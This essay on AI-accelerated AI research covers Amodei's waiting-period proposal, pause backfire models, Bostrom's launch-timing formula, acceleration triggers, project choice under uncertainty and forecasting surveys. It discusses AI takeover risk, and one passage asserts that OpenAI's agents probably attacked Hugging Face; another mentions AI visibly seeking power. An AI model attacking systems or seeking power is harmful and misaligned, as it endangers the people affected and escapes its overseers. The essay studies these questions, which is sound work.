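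Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If AI doubled the speed of safety research, two extra years would provide four years' worth of research, and at 10x they would provide 20. At 1,000x, two years would be far more than researchers could use, and a rival that didn't slow down would need only a few days to overtake everyone.

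In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested that a law could include embedded evaluators, compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and minimum safety standards that companies must meet before they advance further. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models for 60 to 90 days after training it. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that safety work would get narrow exceptions and that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. According to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei likens the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and regulators could extend it.

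### What a waiting period would do

Ord showed that AI can't accelerate without limit if each round of AI improving AI takes some minimum time. A legally required waiting period would set such a minimum. If a round takes a year now and always brings the same percentage gain, a 90-day wait keeps the speed-up below about 4x, a 60-day wait below about 6x and a 14-day wait below about 26x. The limits would be lower once training time is added to the wait, and higher if each round brought larger gains.

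The company could continue its research during the wait using its previous model. At 2x, the rule would slow progress only slightly, because the previous model would be nearly as useful as the new one. At 10x, it would probably slow progress considerably. If a speed-up of 1,000x required many rounds of improvement, the rule would prevent it, at least in countries that enforced it. Companies might try to evade the rule by releasing many small updates and claiming that none was a new model.

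Whether the United States can adopt such a rule without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead and on what its rivals do. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose that American companies automate AI research six months before Chinese ones, and that the waiting period limits only the Americans to a 4x speed-up. By the time the Chinese companies automate, the Americans have done two years' worth of research since automating. If the Chinese companies then move at 10x, they catch up in four months. At 1,000x, they catch up within 18 hours. If AI can only provide a 2x speed-up, the limit has no effect and the Americans stay ahead.

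A 12-month lead doubles the catch-up times, which matters at 10x but hardly at all at 1,000x. Export controls could also help, because a country with fewer chips would probably get a smaller speed-up. Amodei wants to keep these controls partly for that reason, and he opposes a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

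No such agreement looks close. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but they would need much more than that to enforce a common speed limit.

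Critics also disagree about whether the November proposals go too far or not far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects established companies to shape the rules and keep competitors out. Zvi supports the audits and risk assessments but doubts they will restrain a company determined to get around them.

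Le Pogam's objection is stronger if the speed-up is small, because officials would gain lasting power over an industry that might have been manageable without giving them that power. At 10x, an unaccountable regulator would still be dangerous, but an unaccountable company with a three-month lead would be dangerous too.

### Could a pause make later progress faster?

A pause may stop one source of progress while others continue. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats AI capability as the combined result of spending, chip efficiency and software efficiency. In the model, takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level. If software research stops while spending and chip efficiency keep rising, takeoff starts with more software improvements left for AI to find.

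Suppose takeoff starts after six more tenfold improvements. Chips and spending together provide one a year, and software provides another, with room for ten software improvements in all. Without a pause, takeoff starts in three years, with seven tenfold software improvements left. If software research pauses for the first two years, takeoff starts in four years, with eight left. The two-year pause delays takeoff by only one year and leaves AI one more tenfold software improvement to find at high speed.

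More spending can also make takeoff faster, because the computers that train a larger model can run more copies of it afterwards. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the peak speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 tenfold improvements a year when spending approached its limit three times as fast before takeoff. The post treats a pause in software research as having similar effects but does not simulate one. Some of its parameters are arbitrary, and it leaves out any safety research that people do during the pause. It is better evidence that a badly designed pause could backfire than that a typical one would.

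Suppose a pause delays takeoff by a year but doubles its speed. The time it takes to make three years' worth of capabilities progress then changes as follows:

| Speed-up without the pause | Time without the pause | Time after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 18 months | 9 months |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 1,000x | 26 hours | 13 hours |

Institutions gain a year before takeoff in every case, but during takeoff they lose nine months at a 2x speed-up, less than two months at 10x and 13 hours at 1,000x. If time for people to respond is what matters, the backfire argument is weakest when the speed-up is very large, because takeoff would have left them hardly any time anyway.

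The effect on safety research depends on whether it also doubles in speed. If it does, researchers get the same amount done during takeoff as they would have without the pause. If it doesn't, they lose 18 months' worth of work, whether the original speed-up was 2x or 1,000x. That loss could outweigh a year of human research done during the pause.

The effects of a pause also depend on what it restricts. Amodei's waiting period would let software research continue with older models, so it should leave fewer software improvements still to be made when it ended than a ban on software research would. A cap on chips would also limit how many AI researchers a company could run when the pause ended.

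### The cost of waiting

Delay also leads to more deaths if advanced AI would save lives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who would otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing and disease. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

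That figure compares launching now with never launching. It is usually better to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of death before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom considers a case in which the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, which makes *k* about 0.105. If a research speed-up multiplies *k*, the best waiting times are:

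| Risk if launched today | No speed-up | 2x | 10x | 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 9 months | 19 days |
| 20% | 8 months | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 23 days |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.5 years | 2.9 years | 27 days |

If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a 2x speed-up makes the best wait much longer, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by more. A 1,000x speed-up makes it much shorter, because the research is soon finished. The risk at launch falls as the speed-up grows, from about 19 per cent with no speed-up to 10 per cent at 2x, 2 per cent at 10x and 0.02 per cent at 1,000x. So even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept much less risk if safety research is fast. The 1,000x figures assume that people can keep up with the research and that it doesn't run into diminishing returns, so the real wait would be longer.

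Bostrom favours moving quickly until the first fully capable system exists and then pausing briefly before its wide release, so that researchers can study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for another year, and 5 per cent after that. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best pause is about 16 months. He warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again, and that a pause could push research into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

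These results consider only the interests of existing people, though he acknowledges that other considerations matter. Anyone who also cares about future generations would probably accept a longer delay, since extinction would mean those generations never live. The results also depend heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, launching immediately would be better than never launching only if the risk was below 33 per cent.

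### If the speed-up is modest

Some researchers doubt that AI progress will speed up enough to need slowing down. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he sees no cause for concern and expects AI simply to keep progressing, perhaps somewhat faster. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

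If the speed-up stays around 2x, ordinary regulation has a good chance of keeping up. A safety standard that takes 18 months to write would be three years' worth of research behind when it appears, which is awkward but manageable if the regulator updates it regularly. Governments could require testing and incident reports, hold companies liable for harm, and tighten the rules as they learn from accidents. Workers and schools would have years to adapt. Halting research would have real drawbacks, and there would be no runaway takeoff for it to prevent.

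Today's systems can do harm even if the speed-up is modest. OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face without any large acceleration of research, and a rule requiring companies to contain such agents would be worthwhile at any speed-up. Amodei's proposals for testing, risk assessments and independent evaluators are close to ordinary regulation, and according to NTV, he compares them to the rules for aircraft and medicines. The waiting period is harder to justify if the speed-up never exceeds 2x, but it would also do little harm in that case.

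At a 10x speed-up, this approach fails mainly because it relies on learning from accidents. If a regulator needs a year to investigate an accident and change the rules, the systems it regulates will have advanced by ten years' worth of research in the meantime. At 1,000x, effectively only the rules in force when the speed-up begins matter.

### Precautions that start at a measured speed-up

People who disagree about the size of the speed-up could still agree on what to do if it happens. A government could adopt ordinary rules now and make stricter ones take effect automatically once AI research has accelerated by a certain factor. Sceptics should have little objection to this, because they don't expect the stricter rules ever to apply. Anthropic monitors its own progress for a sustained 2x acceleration and had not found one when it last reported.

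The word "sustained" is there for a good reason. A single successful model can make progress look twice as fast for a few months, and false alarms would be expensive. But confirming that an acceleration has lasted also takes time. If the speed-up doubles every D months, and *lag* is the number of months it takes to confirm the acceleration and respond, then

Speed-up when precautions begin = trigger × 2^(lag/D)

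Suppose it takes three months to confirm a 2x acceleration and three more to put the precautions in place. The table shows how large the speed-up would be by then, and how low the trigger would have to be for precautions to begin before it passed 10x:

| Speed-up doubles every | Speed-up when precautions begin | Highest trigger that keeps it below 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8x | 7.1x |
| 5.4 months | 4.3x | 4.6x |
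| 3 months | 8x | 2.5x |
| 1 month | 128x | none |

The 5.4-month row corresponds to Chan and colleagues' calculation that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A 2x trigger would work on that path. If the speed-up doubled every month, no trigger would work, because precautions would have to begin before there was any speed-up to measure. Agreeing on the response in advance would help somewhat. If that let precautions start a week after confirmation, they would begin at a speed-up of about 3x instead of 4.3x on the first path, but still at about 19x if the speed-up doubled every month.

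A trigger based on the historical trend would miss a speed-up that only made up for good ideas becoming harder to find, so a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without setting off the trigger. A large purchase of chips could also trigger the precautions even if AI contributed nothing. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever measure kept them just below the limit, so outside evaluators should have access to the underlying data.

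The share of research that AI does with little supervision may give an earlier warning than the speed-up itself. By Amdahl's law, progress doubles only once AI does at least half the work, so a rule could require precautions when the share reaches, say, 40 per cent. Such a rule would probably cause more false alarms, because AI might take over the easy tasks and then stop improving at the difficult ones.

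Amodei's waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting an acceleration. Regulators could keep it short while measured progress stayed near its usual pace, and lengthen it if the pace doubled. Even if they measured the acceleration too late, the short wait would already be limiting how much each model could speed up work on the next.

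## How should people choose projects when the size is uncertain?

A researcher choosing a project has to consider both how likely each size of speed-up is and how much she could change if it happened, which is what writers on AI strategy call her leverage. If she plans only for the most likely speed-up, she may ignore a less likely one in which her work would matter far more. But she may spend years preparing for something that almost certainly won't happen if she looks only at where her leverage is greatest.

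She should multiply the two. A 10 per cent chance of preventing 50 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of preventing 10 deaths both prevent five deaths on average, so there is no general reason to prefer the likely scenario or the important one. With several scenarios,

Value of a project = sum over scenarios of (probability × improvement the project makes)

### Three projects and three speed-ups

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the speed-up will be 2x, a 40 per cent chance of 10x and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000x. She could join a long research programme run by people, prepare for research done by AI, or work on ways to control the pace of AI development. The payoffs below are invented, but they broadly follow the earlier comparison of safety projects:

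| Project | 2x | 10x | 1,000x | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long human-run programme | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Preparing for AI-run research | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Controlling the pace | 2 | 5 | 12 | 4.2 |

The long programme comes out best, even though it would be worthless at 1,000x. Controlling the pace has the highest payoff in the table and the lowest expected value, because a payoff of 12 with a 10 per cent chance adds only 1.2. Different probabilities change the ranking:

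| Chance of 2x / 10x / 1,000x | Long programme | Preparing for AI-run research | Controlling the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 25% / 5% | **8.0** | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | **6.6** | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 5.4 | **6.3** | 4.8 |
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 5.2 | 5.4 | **5.9** |

If the chance of 1,000x stays at 10 per cent, preparing for AI-run research becomes a better choice than the long programme once the chance of 2x falls below about 38 per cent. In the bottom row, controlling the pace is the best project even though 2x is still the most likely size.

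Changing the payoffs can have the same effect. At the original probabilities, controlling the pace would win if its payoff at 1,000x were more than 36 instead of 12. So two people who agree on the probabilities can still choose different projects, and more evidence about the speed-up wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### What a better forecast is worth

With a perfect forecast, the researcher would choose the long programme at 2x, preparation at 10x and pace control at 1,000x. Her expected value would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 12 = 9.4. Without a forecast it is 6.6, so the forecast is worth 2.8. If her results are proportional to the time she puts in, she could spend almost 30 per cent of her time getting this forecast and still do better than she would without it.

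A partial answer could be nearly as useful. If she learned only whether the speed-up would exceed 2x, she could choose between the long programme and preparation accordingly, and her expected value would rise by 2.2. Learning only whether it would reach 1,000x would add 1.2, so she should investigate the 2x question first.

### Why a field should spread its work

One person can usually specialise, since expertise takes years to build and she would achieve little by splitting her week between three projects. A field of 100 people faces diminishing returns on each project, because the first people do the most valuable parts and later arrivals increasingly duplicate their work.

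Suppose a project's payoff grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. If all 100 people join the long programme, their expected payoff is 66. The expected payoff is highest, at about 94, if about 49 join the programme, 31 prepare for AI-run research and 20 work on controlling the pace. If all 100 have already joined the programme, one more person would add only 0.33 by joining them, but 4.2 by being the first to work on controlling the pace.

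An individual may therefore need precise probabilities less than she needs to know what other people are working on. Once the field has the right split of people across projects, an extra person of average ability adds about the same amount to any project, so each person should choose the one she would be unusually good at.

The field spreads its work because returns diminish; uncertainty alone would not be enough reason to do so. If twice as many people always achieved twice as much, all 100 should join the long programme, however unsure they were about the speed-up. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that the same risk can also arise in different ways at different times, so each period needs its own kind of work. For example, severe damage from climate change within a decade would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects rather than accumulated industrial emissions.

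### Where an extra researcher matters most

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, even though a slow one would be better for the world. Like Shlegeris, they expect other people to do far more of the work in a slow takeoff, perhaps hundreds of times as much as had been done before. A year of research done now would therefore add much less if takeoff is slow than if it is fast.

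*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* gives another reason present work might matter less in a slow takeoff. AI that is very capable but not yet superhuman could change the economy and society so much that today's organisations and policies are irrelevant by the critical time.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) formalizes the argument about neglected scenarios. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work people will do before they need the solution. If a slow takeoff is nine times as likely as a fast one but attracts 100 times as much work, an extra year of research has about 11 times as much expected value in the fast takeoff as in the slow one.

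Being neglected makes a fast-takeoff scenario worth working on only if the takeoff would leave enough time to solve the problem, because otherwise extra work may achieve little.

Cotton-Barratt applied the model to dates, comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the quantities, and he used their medians:

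- early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI;
- present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people foresee the near future better;
- the problem of later AI would receive ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI. In a second model, present work attracts more people to a problem, so its effect compounds. On the median estimates, this model made work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, so he saw a case for a portfolio that included both kinds of work.

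Multiplying the lowest estimates for all three quantities in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. He noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

Leverage can also reverse a career decision. In an example from a post on the blog Multiplier, someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that makes her 40 per cent more effective until 2036. The post uses Greenblatt's rough estimate that 15 per cent of the importance of all decisions about AI falls before 2029 and 45 per cent falls between 2029 and 2036. Starting the job right away scores 15 + 45 = 60. Taking the degree first loses the 15 but raises the 45 by 40 per cent to 63, so it is slightly better.

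The post then gives work before 2029 three times as much leverage, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. The job now scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. The post admits that the multiplier may be totally wrong, but the job would score higher with any multiplier above 1.2.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warn that anyone planning for an important but unlikely scenario should consider whether their choices change how likely it is. A technical researcher can reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing what to study, because the choice hardly affects the speed of takeoff, but someone choosing a strategy can't, because the strategy may change the probabilities. For instance, AI modelled closely on the brain would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But it might also be worse at improving itself,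 which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much someone could achieve if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. It argues that the usual reasons for planning around early AI, that few people are prepared for it and that it is more dangerous, leave out how good the future would be if people avoided disaster.

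For people trying to prevent AI from seizing control,

Leverage = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Two contributors estimated the second term, counting a nearly ideal future as 1. They multiplied the chances that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values are given power, and that those people make no serious mistakes in developing their values or compromising with one another.

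| Date of full automation | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A future without a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much with automation in 2035 as in 2027 on the first estimate, and 1.54 times as much on the second. The main problem with 2027 is that a few people are more likely to seize power, while in 2045 it is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence. The first estimate for 2045 looks too low, since its four listed probabilities multiply to 0.16, but 2035 is still the best date with either figure.

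If a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would therefore need to reduce it by more than 1.29 or 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there. She also has to weight each scenario by its probability. If she thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, she would need to reduce the risk by more than about 2.6 or 3.1 points in 2027 to make it the better scenario to plan for.

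Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have enough of an advantage in the 2027 scenario to focus on it. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects have to hire and train people before they can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars, which takes more than a year or two. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long time to pay for large numbers of AIs that do research and that people can still control. Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045 to people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, because their work benefits from the higher chance in that scenario that humanity avoids a takeover.

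These figures are weak evidence. The contributors call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 ahead. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

The note also doesn't directly show how to plan for a 2x or a 1,000x speed-up, because it varies the date of automation. It treats takeoff speed as partly dependent on that date, for two reasons. First, AI can improve software faster than it can expand chip production, and software research will probably be automated first. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, automation will arrive later and takeoff will be slower. Comparing 2027 with 2035 therefore partly means comparing a fast takeoff with a slower one.

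The effects of timing and takeoff speed can be partly separated. The first estimate puts the risk of a coup in the United States, if it becomes the dominant power, at 22 per cent for 2027 and 10 per cent for 2035. If automation came in 2027 but a slower takeoff reduced that risk to 10 per cent, the advantage of 2035 would shrink from 1.29 to about 1.15. A slower takeoff would probably improve the other chances too, so someone who expects early automation but only a 2x speed-up shouldn't use the 2027 figures unchanged. Such people may be common. An article in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, suggests that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is between people who all expect general AI soon but disagree about what will follow.

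### Hedging, specialising and waiting for evidence

Hedging means giving up some expected value for protection against a bad case. If the researcher in the example splits her time equally between the long programme and preparing for AI-run research, and her results are proportional to her time, she gets 6.5 at 2x, 6 at 10x and 3 at 1,000x. Her expected value falls from 6.6 to 5.95, but her worst result rises from 0 to 3. Hedging is attractive to someone who has to avoid complete failure, such as a government responsible for public safety. One researcher among thousands has less reason to split her own time, because the field can hedge by having different people work on different projects.

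In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving early AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants, because the world is least prepared for it, while betting means acting as though it will come early. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have started to bet.

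Ord thinks people are underrating slow projects. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without that risk. Similarly, the long programme in the example keeps 66 per cent of the value it would have if the speed-up were certain to be 2x. These losses are substantial, but a person's best project is often several times better than their second best, so it can still be worth choosing even if it is slow.

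A commenter on *Broad timelines* replied that most people should still focus on early AI. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years at about 25 per cent, and argued that work aimed at early AI remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. If this is right, focusing on early AI sacrifices less if AI comes later than Ord's distinction suggests. Another commenter disputed that the field is hedging at all, arguing that too few people work on delaying AI and that many who study problems other than alignment assume they will have plenty of time.

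People can also start with the project that looks best now and commit to changing it if certain evidence appears. Suppose the researcher has five years, her results build up steadily, and she learns the true size of the speed-up after one year. She starts with the long programme and switches if necessary, which gives an expected value of 0.2 × 6.6 + 0.8 × 9.4 = 8.8. If she learns the size only after four years, the expected value is 7.2.

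Waiting works badly for very large speed-ups. If nothing the researcher starts after discovering a 1,000x speed-up is useful, the 8.8 falls to 7.9. Some people in the field therefore have to work on controlling the pace before they have any evidence that it will be necessary, just as governments can't rely on a threshold that triggers too late. The researcher should also write down in advance what evidence would make her switch, because after several years on a programme she will have strong reasons to explain it away.

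Funders can switch more easily, since they can spend the same money on any project. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly a funder should spend to make advanced AI safer. The model allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before general AI arrives, after which the funder knows the date and wants to spend all remaining money. The paper tentatively concludes that funders, who were then collectively spending at most 3 per cent of their capital each year, should spend at least 5 per cent, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. But its main results assume that the funder spends nothing after the alarm, so they don't show how much to keep in reserve for a sudden speed-up.

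### Finding questions that could change the choice

The value of a commitment triggered by evidence depends on which evidence its author chooses to watch for. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, for about an hour each. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10 per cent likely, that would substantially change the estimate. These events were usually a series of increasingly strong warning signs at three successive dates. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

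The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened or didn't. A question scored well if its answer would change their estimate a lot on average, so a question about an event that almost certainly won't happen scored badly, even if the event would completely change their minds.

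McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

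Answering even the best questions would remove little of the uncertainty. The top question, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective, scored 6.3 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean that the answer removed all the uncertainty. A popular question about when machines will match human intelligence scored 0.14 per cent. The results also depend on difficult judgements by very few people, with some judgements made in under a minute. The superforecasters, who were mostly sceptical of extinction risk, valued questions about concrete harms, while the more worried experts preferred questions about AI's capabilities and alignment.

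An event can also give reasons to both raise and lower an estimate of a risk. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred expressed surprise that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot, such as an AI system visibly seeking power. A warning shot suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Research speed-ups would pose a similar problem, because clear evidence of a 10x speed-up might lead governments to slow the research down.

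Researchers could adapt the method to study the size of the speed-up instead of extinction. But McCaslin and colleagues score questions by how much the answers would change someone's beliefs, whereas a researcher choosing a project needs answers that could change her decision.

One such question might be whether, by the end of 2027, AI agents can repeat the task that Kirgis and colleagues set and have the original authors accept most of their papers. Suppose she gives this a 20 per cent chance. If it happened, she would lower her chance of 2x to 20 per cent and keep 10x four times as likely as 1,000x. Preparing for AI-run research would then be worth about 6.7 and the long programme about 4.6, so she would switch to preparing for AI-run research and gain 2.1. If it didn't happen, she would stay with the long programme. Knowing the answer before she chose a project would therefore be worth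 0.2 × 2.1, or about 0.4, which is 15 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast.

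## How do people respond when their forecasts change?

New evidence about the speed-up changes what people do only if they revise their forecasts, decide that they should do something different, and then do it. Suppose a safety researcher who expects a 2x speed-up learns that AI agents can now do research projects that take people months. She might dismiss the result as a fluke and keep her forecast. She might raise her forecast to 10x but see no reason to do different work. Or she might decide that she should prepare to supervise AI agents that do research, but stay in her old programme because her funding and colleagues are there.

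Few people who see the evidence may act differently because of it. For example, if half of them change their forecasts, 40 per cent of those change their view of what to do, and 30 per cent of those act on it, only 6 per cent of the original group behave differently.

People who change their forecast but not their plans aren't necessarily making a mistake, since the same project may be best for both a 10x and a 1,000x speed-up. Researchers who measure only behaviour can't tell whether people ignored the evidence, were slow to act, or correctly decided that it made no difference to their plans.

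### Changing a forecast

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. It asked for the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, with the growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024 fitting into two years. Participants also said how their forecasts would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. These were the median answers:

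| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Chance if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the superforecasters and the experts shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed at such projects, in which case they would learn little from its success. Both groups thought they would learn even less from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, since many of them already expected that by 2027. One participant compared training a model for the benchmark to teaching to the test.

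If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, that would be stronger evidence. The experts giving forecasts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

These numbers are fragile. With ten superforecasters, the median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so one or two people could move it by several points. Participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and some seem to have understood the definitions differently. The experts were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Above all, participants were predicting how they would react to evidence they had not yet seen. Someone who says a result would double her estimate may find reasons to discount that result when it arrives.

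Evidence can bring forecasts closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and superforecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. After they learned the results, their forecasts of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range. But they also saw one another's forecasts, so some may have been following the group rather than the evidence.

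No comparable trial exists for the research speed-up. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting how automated AI research will develop. Most of what outsiders know comes from what AI companies choose to publish. A forecaster who barely changes her estimate after reading a company's latest figures may therefore be stubborn, or she may be right to give weak evidence little weight.

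People also revise their forecasts of dates without revising their forecasts of the speed-up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, begun in April 2026, in which participants predicted when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, whereas in the earlier pilot the superforecasters were the more sceptical group about a threefold acceleration. The two surveys had different participants, who predicted a date in the later survey and the amount of acceleration in the pilot.

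### Agreeing on the speed-up but not on its effects

People who expect the same speed-up can still disagree about its effects on the world. METR and its partners also asked about four extreme outcomes, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every outcome, the experts' median estimate was over 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so they remained far apart.

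The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would mean that general AI had arrived, and that it would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it would mean general AI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

Suppose a threefold acceleration would triple both groups' estimates of the chance of some disaster, from 18 to 54 per cent for the experts and from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent for the superforecasters. A government that prepares for any disaster with at least a 5 per cent chance would make the same decision before and after the change, preparing if it trusted the experts and not preparing if it trusted the superforecasters.

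A larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern among economists. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or even days. Economists gave this a 14 per cent chance on average. When they assumed it would happen, their median forecast of US growth in 2030 rose only from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent a year. They expected slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and an ageing population to hold growth back.

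Karger and colleagues then measured the sources of variation in the economists' growth forecasts. Disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 per cent of the variation, while disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The comparison is imperfect because two economists could read the same scenario and imagine different AI systems. Still, convincing these economists that AI will improve faster would probably do little to settle their disagreement about growth.

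A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than did participants in the main study, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Yet the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed. If this reflects a change over time rather than a difference between the groups, people came to expect faster AI progress but hardly changed their economic forecasts.

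### Changing a view of what to do

Governments might act sooner if the public expected powerful AI sooner and demanded a response. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether forecasts change public attitudes in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on their group. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

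Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing their jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, concern about unemployment was higher than in the control group, but support for the policies was not.

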